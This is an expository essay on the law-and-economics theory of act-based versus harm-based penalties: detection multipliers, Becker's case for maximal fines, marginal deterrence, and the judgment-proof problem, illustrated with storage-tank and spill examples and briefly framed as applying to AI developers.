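# Act-based and harm-based penalties: the economics of deterring risky conduct, applied to AI developers

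## What act-based and harm-based penalties are

An act-based sanction is a penalty for doing something dangerous, whether or not it causes harm, such as a speeding ticket. A harm-based sanction applies only if the dangerous act causes harm, as when a court orders a careless driver to pay for a collision. Lawmakers must choose one or combine them wherever conduct creates a risk of harm, including in chemical storage, fire safety, nuclear power and, more recently, AI development. Economists have a fairly well-developed theory of how large each kind of penalty should be and when each works better.

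*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) illustrates the difference between act-based and harm-based penalties with a firm that stores toxic chemicals in a substandard tank. The tank has a 10% chance of rupturing, and a rupture would do $10 million of harm, so the expected harm from using it is 0.10 × $10 million = $1 million. If the state penalizes the firm only when the tank ruptures, the penalty that deters correctly is $10 million, the full harm. If the state penalizes the firm simply for using the tank, the correct penalty is $1 million, the expected harm.

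The two penalties have the same effect because the owner compares the gain from using the bad tank with the expected fine. Let g be that gain (the money saved by not buying a sound tank), h the harm a rupture would do, q the probability of a rupture, and f the fine. If the owner is fined only after a rupture, the expected fine is qf. With f equal to h, the owner uses the bad tank only if g > qh, which here means a gain above $1 million. If the owner is fined for the act itself, the fine is certain, and setting f equal to qh gives the same test. Under either rule, an owner who would save $600,000 buys the sound tank, and an owner who would save $1.5 million keeps the bad one.

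A good penalty can let an owner keep a dangerous tank because the theory aims to maximize social welfare. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, takes social welfare to be the benefits people get from their acts, minus the harm they do and the costs of enforcing the law. A fine doesn't count as a cost because it only moves money from the owner to the state, but prison does because it uses up resources. An owner who saves $1.5 million while creating $1 million of expected harm leaves society $500,000 better off on average, before enforcement costs. Deterrence, in this literature, means discouraging acts through the threat of a penalty, and the aim is to discourage only acts whose expected harm exceeds their benefits.

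Society therefore loses when the penalty is too low or too high. Too low a penalty causes underdeterrence. If the penalty on rupture is $4 million, the expected penalty is only $400,000, so the owner who would save $600,000 uses the bad tank, and society loses $400,000 on average. Too high a penalty causes overdeterrence. If the penalty is $20 million, the expected penalty is $2 million, so the owner who would have saved $1.5 million buys the sound tank, and society forgoes the $500,000.

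Some people question whether the gains from harmful acts belong in the calculation. Polinsky and Shavell cite the economist George Stigler as one of them, and note that excluding those gains would call for more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. The case for excluding gains seems stronger for theft than for a firm's savings on storage.

The equivalence of the two penalties rests on four assumptions, and it is easy to think of cases where each one fails.

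One condition is that enforcement is certain, meaning that the state finds every bad tank or traces every rupture to its owner. Another is that the owner has enough assets, written y, to pay either fine. A firm worth $2 million could pay the $1 million fine for using the tank but not the $10 million fine for the rupture. The owner must also be risk-neutral, which means judging a gamble only by its average outcome. A risk-neutral owner considers a one in ten chance of losing $10 million as bad as losing $1 million for sure, while a risk-averse owner would prefer the certain loss.

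The remaining assumption is that both the state and the owner know the risk. The state needs the 10% figure to set the act-based fine, and the owner needs it to weigh the threat of the harm-based one. Shavell gives the example of someone who uses an insecticide without knowing that it is carcinogenic, though the state knows. The threat of a penalty for causing cancer would do little to change that user's behavior.

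Obidzinski (2016), in *Act-Based Sanctions*, shows that the equivalence can also fail when offenders spend effort on avoiding punishment or when punishment is itself costly. The law review article *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* makes the broader point that the timing of intervention would not matter if information were perfect, actors were fully rational, and credit or insurance markets were complete.

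Even where every assumption holds, the two penalties fall on different sets of people. Garoupa and Obidzinski (2006), in *The Scope of Punishment*, find that with risk-neutral offenders both deter equally, but act-based sanctions are smaller and punish more people. Suppose a hundred owners each save enough with the bad tank to use it despite the penalty, and about ten tanks rupture. Harm-based fines collect $10 million from each of those ten owners, while act-based fines collect $1 million from each of the hundred. Both rules collect about $100 million, but about ninety of the owners who pay under the act-based rule have hurt nobody.

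### Strict and fault-based rules

So far every owner who used the tank, or whose tank ruptured, has had to pay. That is a strict rule. A fault-based rule charges only people who fell below a required standard of care. In the tank example an owner is at fault if the saving from the bad tank was smaller than the expected harm, in other words if using it was not worth the risk. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, sets out strict and fault-based versions of both kinds of penalty. Applied to the tank, they look like this:

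| Rule | Who pays | Fine | What the authority must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, harm-based | Every owner whose tank ruptures | $10 million | The harm that occurred |
| Fault-based, harm-based | Owners whose tank ruptures and who saved less than $1 million | $10 million | The harm, its probability and the owner's gain |
| Strict, act-based | Every owner who uses a substandard tank | $1 million | The probability of harm, and the size of a harm that may never happen |
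| Fault-based, act-based | Owners who use a substandard tank and save less than $1 million | $1 million | The same, plus the owner's gain |

All four rules lead to the same choices of tank when the assumptions hold. Under a fault-based rule, the owner who would save $600,000 faces the full fine and so buys the sound tank, while the owner who would save $1.5 million is not at fault and pays nothing even after a rupture. If the authority never makes mistakes, nobody pays a fine under such a rule. An excessive fine is also less of a concern, because it doesn't apply to people whose acts are worth doing. If the authority can make mistakes, that protection is weaker, and a very large fine can deter those people as well.

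The fault-based rule doesn't control how much of the activity people do. Careful driving still causes some accidents per mile, but a careful driver is never at fault and so doesn't pay for the expected harm from an extra mile. Polinsky and Shavell show that people will then do too much of the activity, however carefully they do it. A strict rule also makes people pay for the harm they cause despite being careful, so they choose both the right level of care and the right amount of activity.

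The tank example involves a yes-or-no choice, but the same logic applies when safety is a matter of degree, as it usually is. Let x be the amount the owner spends on precautions and q(x) the probability of a rupture, which falls as x rises. The best x for society minimizes the sum of precaution costs and expected harm, x + q(x)h. An owner who must pay h after any rupture faces the same expected total and so picks the same x. The owner also picks that x if the state charges q(x)h up front, based on the precautions it finds, but the state must then know how q changes with every dollar of precaution.

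### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

Penalties are only one way the law can address danger. Shavell's chapter on the general structure of the law distinguishes three points at which the law can intervene.

The state can prevent a risky act before it happens, for example by fencing off a reservoir so that nobody can pollute the water or by refusing a nuclear plant permission to operate. After the act, it can impose an act-based sanction, whether or not harm follows. A hotel that operates without required sprinklers pays a fine even if it never has a fire, and a person who shoots at someone and misses has still committed a crime. After harm has occurred, the state can impose a harm-based sanction, such as damages for an injury or a fine for a toxic spill.

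Different branches of law apply at different points on this timeline. Under tort law, private victims sue for compensation after they have been harmed. Safety regulation is public and applies earlier. An inspector can prevent a restaurant from opening until it passes inspection, or impose an act-based sanction by fining it later for failing to mark its exits. An injunction, a court order to stop or refrain from doing something, also applies at these earlier stages, but a private party requests it, as when neighbors want someone with ferocious dogs to give them up. Criminal law covers the whole timeline. Police take a gun away from someone about to fire it, prosecutors charge attempted murder when the shot misses, and courts punish more severely when it kills.

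Several of these penalties can apply to the same conduct. A driver can get a ticket for speeding and also owe damages for a crash on the same trip.

The scheme treats each person as choosing a single act, which Shavell admits is a simplification. Someone might brandish a gun and then shoot it. Taking the gun away after the brandishing counts both as prevention of the shooting and as a response to the act of brandishing. When an activity has several stages, the label depends on which stage is being classified.

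Shavell suggests in his chapter on public enforcement that governments may use act-based sanctions more often than harm-based ones, since people can violate safety, environmental and many financial rules without causing harm. Garoupa and Obidzinski likewise find act-based sanctions very common in regulation and administrative law, and describe harm-based sanctions as the usual form in criminal law. Crimes of attempt are a large exception in criminal law.

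### Where the theory comes from

Jeremy Bentham treated punishment as a calculation in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). His first rule was that a punishment must at least outweigh the profit of the offence, and he thought the law should aim to prevent mischief only where prevention is worth while. Economists then mostly left the subject alone until 1968, when Gary Becker published *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted in 1974), which he called a "resurrection" of Bentham and of the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria. Becker showed that if catching offenders costs nothing, the best fine equals the marginal harm, which is the harm done by one more offence. Donald Wittman's *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977) addressed the timing of enforcement, which it treated as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. Steven Shavell's *Liability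 for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what administration costs. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), formalises the comparison. Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) sorts enforcement methods by the type of sanction, the stage at which it applies and who takes the action, and the 2003 chapter follows this scheme.

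Becker based the penalty on the victim's harm rather than the offender's profit, which makes deterrence less sensitive to courts' errors when the harm far exceeds the gain. Shavell gives the example of an act that earns the offender $1,000 and does $1 million of harm. If the penalty equals the gain and a court underestimates the gain at $950, the offender still profits by $50. A penalty equal to the harm would deter the act even if the court underestimated the harm by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

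A fine equal to harm also spares the authority from having to judge whether each act is harmful on balance. Becker's example is antitrust, where economists disagreed about whether every restraint of trade is bad for the economy. He pointed out that, under such a fine, firms would drop the restraints that did more harm than good and keep the others, paying for the harm they caused. The authority would still have to measure the harm, which Becker conceded is difficult.

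The storage-tank result assumes that the risk is known, that the owner can pay and that enforcement is certain. These assumptions correspond to three of the four grounds in Shavell's 1984 comparison. The tank example leaves out the fourth, administrative cost. Designing a real penalty means relaxing the assumptions one at a time. Certain enforcement is the natural one to drop first, because a fine equal to the harm is too small if many offenders never pay it.

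## Setting the fine when many violations go undetected

Someone who expects to escape a fine three times out of four will treat it as if it were a quarter of its size.

*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of detection. If the fine is $1,000, an offender pays $250 on average, and anyone who gains more than that goes ahead. The right fine is $4,000, because the average payment is then $1,000, equal to the harm.

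The detection probability, p, is the chance that the state finds a violation and makes the offender pay. If the fine is f, the expected fine is pf. As with the tank, the expected fine should equal the harm h, so the fine should be f = h/p. The factor 1/p is the multiplier. It is 4 when detection is 25% and 100 when detection is 1%. Bentham had the essentials of this formula in 1789.

The fine can be less precise under a fault-based rule. Suppose the offender could have prevented the $1,000 harm with a $700 precaution. At 25% detection, any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution cheaper than the expected fine. A fine of $4,000 works, and so does one of $40,000 if courts make no mistakes.

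The basic formula also leaves out the cost of imposing a fine. If that cost is k, Polinsky and Shavell show that the fine should be h/p + k, since the offender caused that expense too. Costs that arise earlier in a case need scaling up, because some cases fail. Suppose an offense does $1,000 of harm, and the state catches 25% of offenders, spends $300 prosecuting each one, wins half the cases and spends $100 collecting each fine. An offender has a 12.5% chance of being fined, so the $1,000 of harm becomes $8,000. The $300 becomes $600, because only half of prosecutions succeed. The $100 is not scaled up, because the state spends it only when it collects a fine. The total fine is $8,700.

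Setting the fine at h/p requires knowing p, which Shavell acknowledges can be hard to estimate. When a restaurant breaks a kitchen safety rule, for example, the authority has to estimate how likely it was that an inspection would occur, an employee would report the problem or a customer would notice it. Offenders also respond to the probability they perceive, and they often misjudge or ignore small probabilities. The correct fine is therefore larger than h/p if they underestimate the risk of detection and smaller if they overestimate it.

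Fairness is another obstacle. Shavell suggests that people might think $10 or $20 a fair fine for littering, even if the chance of catching a litterer is so small that the formula gives $200. Most people think a punishment should match the seriousness of the act, regardless of how easily others get away with it.

### The chance of harm and the chance of detection

In the $1,000 example, the act always did harm. When an act only creates a risk, the chance that it causes harm, q, is separate from the chance that the state catches the violation. In the storage tank example, q depends on the tank and was 10%. The chance of catching a violation depends on the enforcers, and it differs between acts and harms. The chance that they find and penalize the risky act, such as using the bad tank, is pA, and the chance that they trace a harm that has already occurred and make the owner pay is pH.

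Take the harm-based fine first. The owner pays only if the tank ruptures and the state then traces the spill, so the expected fine is q × pH × f. It should equal the expected harm, qh. The q appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

f = h/pH.

Under an act-based fine the owner pays whenever the state finds the tank, so the expected fine is pA × f. Setting that equal to qh gives

f = qh/pA.

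In the tank example, h is $10 million and qh is $1 million. If the state traces half of all spills, the fine for a spill should be $20 million. If inspectors find a quarter of all bad tanks, the fine for using one should be $4 million. Either way, the owner of a bad tank pays $1 million on average.

The likely mistake with harm-based fines is to correct for q as well as for the probability of detection. No correction for q is needed, because the nine bad tanks in ten that never rupture do no harm for the tenth owner to pay for. A regulator who divided by both probabilities would set the fine at $200 million, and owners would expect to pay $10 million for creating $1 million of expected harm. With act-based fines, the likely mistake is to forget q and start from the full $10 million instead of the $1 million of expected harm. At 25% detection, that gives a fine of $40 million, which is also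 ten times too high.

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, gives an example that separates the chance of harm from the chance of having to pay for it. A firm runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage, and if there is a leak, it has a 25% chance of having to pay. It could alter its operations so that a leak would do only $5 million of damage. That would cut the expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000, so the alteration is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. But because the firm would have only a 25% chance of paying for a leak, the alteration saves it just $2,500 in expected damages. Multiplying the damages by four restores the full $10,000 incentive, with no further adjustment for the 1% risk of a leak.

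### When careful firms are also harder to catch

Craswell's main point is that a firm's chance of paying often depends on how it behaves, while this reasoning assumes that it doesn't. Prosecutors may leave a firm alone if it seems to be making an honest effort, and a careful firm finds it easier to persuade a court that it broke no rule. Taking care then reduces both the amount the firm owes if it has to pay and its chance of having to pay at all. The lower chance of paying can provide much of the deterrence that the multiplier is meant to add.

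Suppose the firm in the example has a 25% chance of paying damages if it leaves its operations alone, but only a 10% chance if it alters them. With no multiplier, altering them cuts its expected damages from $15,000 to $5,000, and this $10,000 saving is exactly the right incentive. A multiplier of four would raise the saving to $40,000, even though it looks correct for a firm that leaves its operations alone and too low for one that alters them. The firm would then pay for alterations costing several times what they are worth.

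The best single multiplier for all firms depends on how quickly the chance of paying falls as a firm improves:

| Chance of paying without the alteration | Chance of paying with it | Best single multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 4 |
| 25% | 20% | 2 |
| 25% | 10% | 1 |
| 25% | 5% | 0.8 |

In the last row even plain compensation deters too much.

A court could still use the traditional formula if it calculated a separate multiplier for each defendant. In the 10% case, the careless firm would pay four times $6 million, or $24 million, and the careful firm would pay ten times $5 million, or $50 million. These fines create the right incentives, but a court would probably not accept making the more careful firm pay about twice as much for a smaller leak. Few legal systems try to set multipliers this way. American antitrust law, for instance, triples damages for every defendant. Craswell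 concludes that the traditional multiplier may be the best choice in fairly few cases, and that in the others it is harder to judge how it compares with the alternatives.

The formula h/p, harm divided by the probability of detection, is reliable only where detection depends little on how badly someone behaved, as with random audits. It should also be unreliable for act-based fines whenever inspectors are more likely to notice the worst violations.

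### Becker's case for very high fines

The analysis so far takes the probability of detection, p, as fixed. It usually is fixed for a judge or regulator setting a single fine, because someone else decides the enforcement budget. A legislature can choose both p and the fine, and Becker saw that this changes the problem, because raising p requires spending on police, inspectors and courts, while raising the fine costs almost nothing.

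In the example of a $4,000 fine with 25% detection, the state could raise the fine to $10,000 and cut detection to 10%. The expected fine would still be $1,000, so risk-neutral offenders would behave as before, and the state would save on enforcement. The same reasoning supports even higher fines and lower detection rates. Becker wrote that with risk-neutral offenders society does best by pushing the probability of conviction "arbitrarily close to zero" while raising the punishment to match.

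In practice a fine can't exceed what the offender owns. Becker didn't formally consider this limit, and much of his analysis assumes smaller fines, but other economists spelled out its implication in 1979. If a fine f is below the offender's wealth y, raising it to y and lowering the detection probability from p to pf/y leaves the expected fine unchanged and makes enforcement cost less. No fine below y can therefore be the best one, so the best fine is everything the offender has. In Shavell's example, each person has $10,000. A $1,000 fine with 10% detection deters no better than a $10,000 fine with 1% detection, and it costs more to enforce.

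That argument doesn't depend on the size of the harm. It implies that the fine for double parking should be a driver's entire savings, provided the police hardly ever check. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's version was "hang offenders with probability zero", as quoted in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011).

### Why economists reject the extreme

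Hardly any economist takes this argument as advice. Most later research has examined the many factors it leaves out.

Becker thought that risk aversion would strengthen the case for rare, large fines, because risk-averse people fear them more than frequent, small ones. This is true of deterrence, but bearing risk is itself a burden, and some of the people who bear it have done things that were worth doing. Shavell illustrates this burden through the state's revenue. A $1,000 fine with 10% detection brings in $100 per offender on average. If the state raises the fine to $10,000, risk-averse people find that prospect so unpleasant that the state might be able to cut detection to 0.1% and still deter them equally well. It would then collect only $10 per offender on average, and taxpayers would have to make up the other $90. If that loss is larger than the saving on enforcement, the extreme fine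 makes society worse off. Shavell says the best fine in an example like this might be $300.

This objection applies less to fault-based rules, which are meant to spare people whose acts were worth doing. It is probably also weaker for large companies whose shareholders spread their money over many firms.

Severe penalties create a second problem when people can choose between a small offense and a large one. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) points out that if the penalty for a minor assault is death, nothing further deters the attacker from murder. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 "had just as well take $5,000". Penalties should also give people who are going to offend anyway a reason not to do something worse, an incentive Stigler called marginal deterrence. If the state takes everything a firm owns for spilling one barrel of waste, it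 has nothing left to threaten when the firm considers spilling fifty.

Marginal deterrence comes automatically if the expected fine equals the harm at every level. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a polluter who faces an expected fine of $100 for each gallon dumped in a lake, and each gallon does $100 of harm. Dumping five gallons then costs $500, and the polluter has the right incentive at every gallon. But when the worst offense already carries the maximum fine and is still underdeterred, they show that the fine for the lesser offense should be lower than h/p. More people will commit the lesser offense, but some of them would otherwise have committed the worse one. The state can also put more effort into detecting the worse offense, if it can target detection that way.

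One enforcement effort often covers many kinds of violation. A traffic patrol catches people who litter, speed or run red lights, and an audit can turn up many kinds of tax violation. Polinsky and Shavell credit Shavell (1991) with working out how this affects Becker's argument for high fines and little enforcement. Suppose a patrol catches 10% of all offenders and every driver has $10,000. For littering that does $20 of harm, the right fine is $200. For an offense that does $1,500 of harm, it would be $15,000, which the driver can't pay, so the state takes the full $10,000 and the expected fine is $1,000. If the patrol catches only 1% of offenders, the state can raise the littering fine to $2,000 and keep the expected fine at $20. But it can't raise the fine for the more serious offense, so that expected fine drops to $100. When one enforcement effort covers everything, its size has to suit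 the worst offenses. Fines for the rest should then rise in step with harm, and only the most harmful acts should carry the maximum.

In Polinsky and Shavell's simple model, wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both weaken deterrence. Wrongful acquittals lower the expected fine for breaking the law, and wrongful convictions raise the expected fine for obeying it. If εA is the chance that a court acquits a guilty defendant and εC the chance that it convicts an innocent one, the fine should satisfy (1 − εA − εC)pf = h. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the $4,000 fine becomes about $4,700.

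Legal error on its own calls for a higher fine. If everyone is risk-neutral, it doesn't undermine Becker's extreme of a maximal fine with rare detection, because raising the fine and cutting detection in proportion leaves an innocent person's expected loss unchanged. The case for lower fines comes from combining error with risk aversion. Law-abiding people often far outnumber offenders, and a maximal fine would expose every one of them to a small chance of ruin. Stigler adds that convicting innocent people reduces public confidence in the enforcement system.

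Becker's argument also treats the fine and the probability of detection as independent, but in practice raising one may lower the other. Becker himself noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, a point he credited to the economist Evsey Domar. If doubling the fine halves the conviction rate, deterrence doesn't improve. A firm that could lose everything over a violation also has good reason to spend money on hiding it, which is a waste for society. Dhami and al-Nowaihi list a related concern from the literature, that very large fines give law enforcers an opportunity to collude in getting offenders acquitted.

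Economists usually assume that people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, but decades of experiments contradict this. Dhami and al-Nowaihi redid the analysis with cumulative prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and Becker's extreme result still held. They take this to strengthen the other explanations, since a more realistic model of decision-making doesn't resolve the problem.

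The strongest objections to raising fines on companies seem to be marginal deterrence, evasion, reluctance to convict and the limit that assets place on what anyone can pay. None of them shows that present fines are high enough. Polinsky and Shavell think there is still much room to apply Becker's basic advice, because many fines are tiny relative to what violators own. They mention parking tickets under $50 and workplace safety fines that are often minuscule beside a company's assets. In such areas, they suggest, the state could double the fines, cut enforcement effort and deter as well as before.

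### Why some underdeterrence is worth accepting

Once the state has settled on the highest fine it is willing to use, it still has to decide how many offenders to catch. It should catch slightly fewer than it would take to make the expected fine equal the harm.

In Shavell's example, an act does $100 of harm, the fine is $10,000 and the chance of detection is 1%, so the expected fine is $100. If the state cuts its enforcement effort by 1%, detection falls to 0.99% and the expected fine falls to $99. The only people who change their behavior are those who gain between $99 and $100 from the act. Each of them does $100 of harm, so society's net loss is less than $1 per person. The first small cut is therefore always worth making. Further cuts lead people with smaller gains to commit the act, which does more net harm, and the state should stop when the net harm from a further cut equals the savings.

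How much enforcement is worthwhile depends on what it costs. Shimshack and Ward (2019) note that American regulatory agencies spend billions of dollars a year on investigations, negotiations and courts, and that penalizing firms brings political pressure from industry and local communities. Shavell says that if an act does little enough harm, it can be best not to enforce the rule at all.

If the state deliberately keeps the expected fine below the harm, we can't treat the fine as a price and infer that anyone willing to pay it gains more than the harm they cause. Some of the people who accept the risk of a fine will be doing more harm than good, and Shavell warns against taking their willingness to pay as proof otherwise.

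Underdeterrence also helps explain why the law punishes repeat offenders more. If fines deterred perfectly, people would commit only offenses whose gains exceeded the harm, so a second offense would be no more of a concern than the first. Polinsky and Shavell show that when the state tolerates some underdeterrence, a heavier penalty for the second offense can help because it gives people another reason to avoid the first. A record of violations is also evidence that someone needs stronger deterrence.

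Getting offenders to report themselves is a cheaper way to deal with undetected violations. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection, so that staying silent costs $100 on average. If the fine for violators who report themselves is $99, a risk-neutral violator will report, and deterrence barely changes. The state no longer has to find the violator, and it may learn of a toxic leak in time to contain it.

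Becker agreed with Bentham that a less certain punishment should be more severe if the probability of punishment is fixed. When the state can choose both the probability and the severity, however, more harmful offenses usually warrant more of each. American figures for 1960 fit that pattern. About 58% of known murders led to a conviction, compared with 11% of known larcenies, and state prisoners served an average of about 121 months for murder before first release, compared with 20 for larceny.

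### How actual fines compare with harm

Real enforcement resembles the theory in that detection rates are low and penalties often exceed the harm of a single offense. It is much less clear that the penalties are high enough to make up for the low detection rates.

Polinsky and Shavell report that the chance of arrest for drunk driving was only about 0.3%. The expected fine was $12.82 in 1986 dollars, roughly a quarter of the expected harm of $47.77. At that arrest rate, a fine of h/p (the harm divided by the chance of arrest) would be about $16,000. They also found that the expected penalty for tax evasion was low. In 1995 the authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns, and the usual penalty was 20% of the unpaid tax, so someone who underpaid by a dollar could expect to pay back about two cents.

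Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1989 study by Mark Cohen in which monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm caused. That study left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so companies' total payments were higher. Drunk drivers also face lawsuits, though insurance and a lack of assets weaken the deterrent. These figures are all decades old and cover only a few kinds of offense. Still, the gaps between penalties and harm are so wide that they are unlikely to be explained by the modest underdeterrence that is optimal, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that society should probably deter more in many areas.

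### Certainty against severity

Whether Becker's trade works depends on how people respond to a higher chance of punishment compared with a larger punishment. In theory, a risk-neutral person reacts equally to a doubling of either one, and a risk-averse person reacts more to a doubling of the fine. Many judges and criminologists, however, have believed that certainty matters more. Becker cited two early studies that supported them, Smigel (1965) and Ehrlich (1967). These used data from American states on seven felonies and found that more certain and more severe punishment were each associated with less crime, and that certainty usually had the larger effect.

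Becker concluded that offenders must like risk, but there are other explanations. Shavell suggests that large penalties may be ineffective because people can't pay them. Doubling a prison sentence may also fall far short of doubling its threat, because much of the damage may come in the first years, through stigma and brutal treatment, and people care less about years that are far away. For both reasons, evidence about felonies is a poor guide to how a solvent company would respond to a larger fine.

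There is less evidence on companies. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, notes that earlier research on regulated firms had estimated the effects of the certainty and severity of punishment separately but had not formally compared them. That research covered workplace safety, illegal waste dumping and water pollution.

The water pollution study, by Shimshack and Ward (2005), linked fines and other enforcement actions at American pulp and paper mills to how well the mills complied afterwards. An additional fine cut the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the mills in the state hadn't been fined, but the effect on them was nearly as strong as the effect on the mill that paid. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. When a regulator fines one mill, the others conclude that it is serious about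 enforcement.

That is a large response, and it suggests that a fine can be worth far more than the money it takes from one offender. The neighboring mills also seem to have raised their estimate of the probability of detection, which fits the point that firms act on the probability they believe in. But this is evidence about the effect of one more fine, whereas Becker's trade means imposing fewer, larger ones. If firms learn how strict a regulator is mainly by watching it fine others, then enormous penalties may deter them less than the formula predicts when the regulator fines almost nobody.

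## Checking whether the wrongdoer could pay

A fine raised to make up for low detection works only if the offender can pay it. Suppose an owner with $10 million causes a $10 million spill. If the state traces only half of all spills, the fine needs to be $20 million, but the owner can pay only half of that. The expected fine is then $5 million, half of what it should be.

A party is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the penalty or damages it could owe. Even a rich firm, such as a large AI developer, can be judgment-proof if it could cause a large enough catastrophe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives hotel fires, oil spills and releases of radioactive material as examples, and notes that spoiled food or a drug with bad side effects could exhaust the assets of even a large enterprise.

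### How limited assets weaken deterrence

Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as a liability of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. In Shavell's model, such a person takes too little care and engages in the risky activity too often. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

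Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives a simple version of the mathematics. As before, the best level of care for society minimizes x + q(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under a strict, harm-based rule, a risk-neutral party with assets y minimizes

x + q(x) × min(y, h),

where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. Society wants the party to keep adding care until the last dollar reduces expected harm by exactly a dollar, so that −q′(x)h = 1. If y is below h, the party stops when −q′(x)y = 1. Each bit of safety saves it less than it saves society, so it stops sooner.

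Similarly, a judgment-proof party may engage in the activity when it shouldn't. If x* is the best level of care, the party should go ahead only if its gain g is at least x* + q(x*)h. A judgment-proof party that takes care x goes ahead whenever g is at least x + q(x)y, which is a lower threshold.

Suppose the owner of the storage tank could add a $300,000 lining that cuts the chance of a rupture from 10% to 5%. The lining reduces expected harm by $500,000, so it is worth buying. But an owner with only $2 million in assets saves just 5% of that, or $100,000, and doesn't buy it. That owner expects to lose $200,000 from using the unlined tank, and so uses it whenever it saves more than $200,000 on storage, even though the expected harm is $1 million.

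### Why a fault-based rule holds up better

The owner gains more from buying the lining under a fault-based rule that requires it, because the lining then removes the owner's liability altogether. Under strict liability, it only reduces the chance that the owner will have to pay.

Under the fault-based rule, the tank owner compares $300,000 with 10% of total assets, instead of 5% under the strict rule. Owners with more than $3 million therefore buy the lining under the fault-based rule, while only those with more than $6 million buy it under the strict rule. Owners with less than $3 million don't buy it under either rule.

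Shavell's Proposition 1 generalizes this result. Under strict liability, parties with very low assets take no care, and above that level their care rises with their assets. Under negligence, a fault-based, harm-based rule, parties with low assets are negligent and take the same inadequate care as under strict liability. Once their assets reach a certain level below h, they take efficient care, although strict liability would still produce too little care at that level. Negligence still allows too much of the activity, as it does when everyone can pay.

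The model assumes that taking care doesn't use up the party's assets, which is true of driving attentively but not of buying a lining. The economist T. R. Beard showed that this assumption can matter a good deal, and Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain the result in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*. A court can't take a dollar that has already been spent on safety, so that dollar costs only 1 − q to a party that would be bankrupt after an accident. An owner with exactly $10 million would even pay $510,000 for a lining that reduces expected harm by $500,000. Parties with very low assets still take too little care, and the effect is small when the probability of harm is small, so it is little comfort for rare catastrophes.

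### Why penalizing the act takes fewer assets

An act-based sanction can deter people who are far too poor to be deterred by a harm-based one. In an example from Shavell's chapter on the structure of the law, an act gives the person who does it a gain of 50 but has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the gain, so society is better off without the act.

If the state penalizes the person only when harm occurs, they have a 10% chance of losing everything. That risk offsets a gain of 50 only if they have at least 500. If the state instead always imposes a penalty of 100 for the act, assets of 50 are enough, because losing them cancels the gain even though the person can't pay the full penalty.

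In general, a harm-based sanction deters only if the wrongdoer has assets of at least g/q, while an act-based sanction that is certain to be imposed requires assets of only g. The gap grows as harm becomes less likely. If the chance of harm were one in 1,000 and the harm were 100,000, the expected harm would still be 100. The wrongdoer would then need assets of 50,000 for a harm-based penalty to deter the act, but still only 50 for the act-based penalty.

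This comparison assumes that the state finds every risky act. If it detects acts with probability pA and traces harms with probability pH, the required assets are g/pA for an act-based sanction and g/(q × pH) for a harm-based one. Suppose the state traces every harm but inspectors find only 5% of risky acts. The act-based penalty in Shavell's example then requires assets of 1,000, twice as much as the harm-based one. The act-based sanction requires fewer assets only if the state is more likely to catch the act than the act is to cause harm that the state traces.

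In Shavell's figures, the gain is also something the state can't take, such as the pleasure of driving. If the gain is cash, a fine that is certain to be imposed can always take it back, so the act-based sanction requires no other assets, while the harm-based one would still require 450. When no feasible penalty is large enough, Shavell suggests that an injunction may be the best way to control a firm that has few assets but could do great harm.

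### A cap on payment is different from a chance of escaping

Limited assets and imperfect detection both reduce the expected penalty, and early work treated them as the same problem. In the simplest model, an owner with $2 million who is sure to face a $10 million liability takes the same care as a rich owner with a 20% chance of having to pay it.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that the equivalence holds only if care affects the probability of harm and not its size. Care often reduces the size of the harm instead, as lifeboats and seat belts do. Suppose the tank owner could build a $300,000 wall that wouldn't prevent a rupture but would cut the damage from $10 million to $5 million. At a 10% chance of rupture, the wall reduces expected harm by $500,000.

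A rich owner with a 70% chance of having to pay saves $350,000 in expected damages by building the wall, and so builds it. An owner with $7 million who is certain to be sued does not. Without the wall, this owner expects to lose 10% of $7 million, or $700,000. With it, the owner spends $300,000 and expects to pay 10% of $5 million, for a total of $800,000. The owner therefore leaves the wall out, despite having enough money to pay in full for the smaller spill. The wall becomes worth building for such an owner when assets reach $8 million.

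A multiplier corrects for the chance of escaping, because the rich owner can pay more when caught. But an owner with $7 million can't pay more than that, so a multiplier doesn't correct for a cap on what the owner can pay.

The law itself sometimes caps what a wrongdoer has to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan mention the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which limited an onshore facility's liability to $350 million. Under such a limit, a firm worth $50 billion has roughly the same incentives as one worth $350 million.

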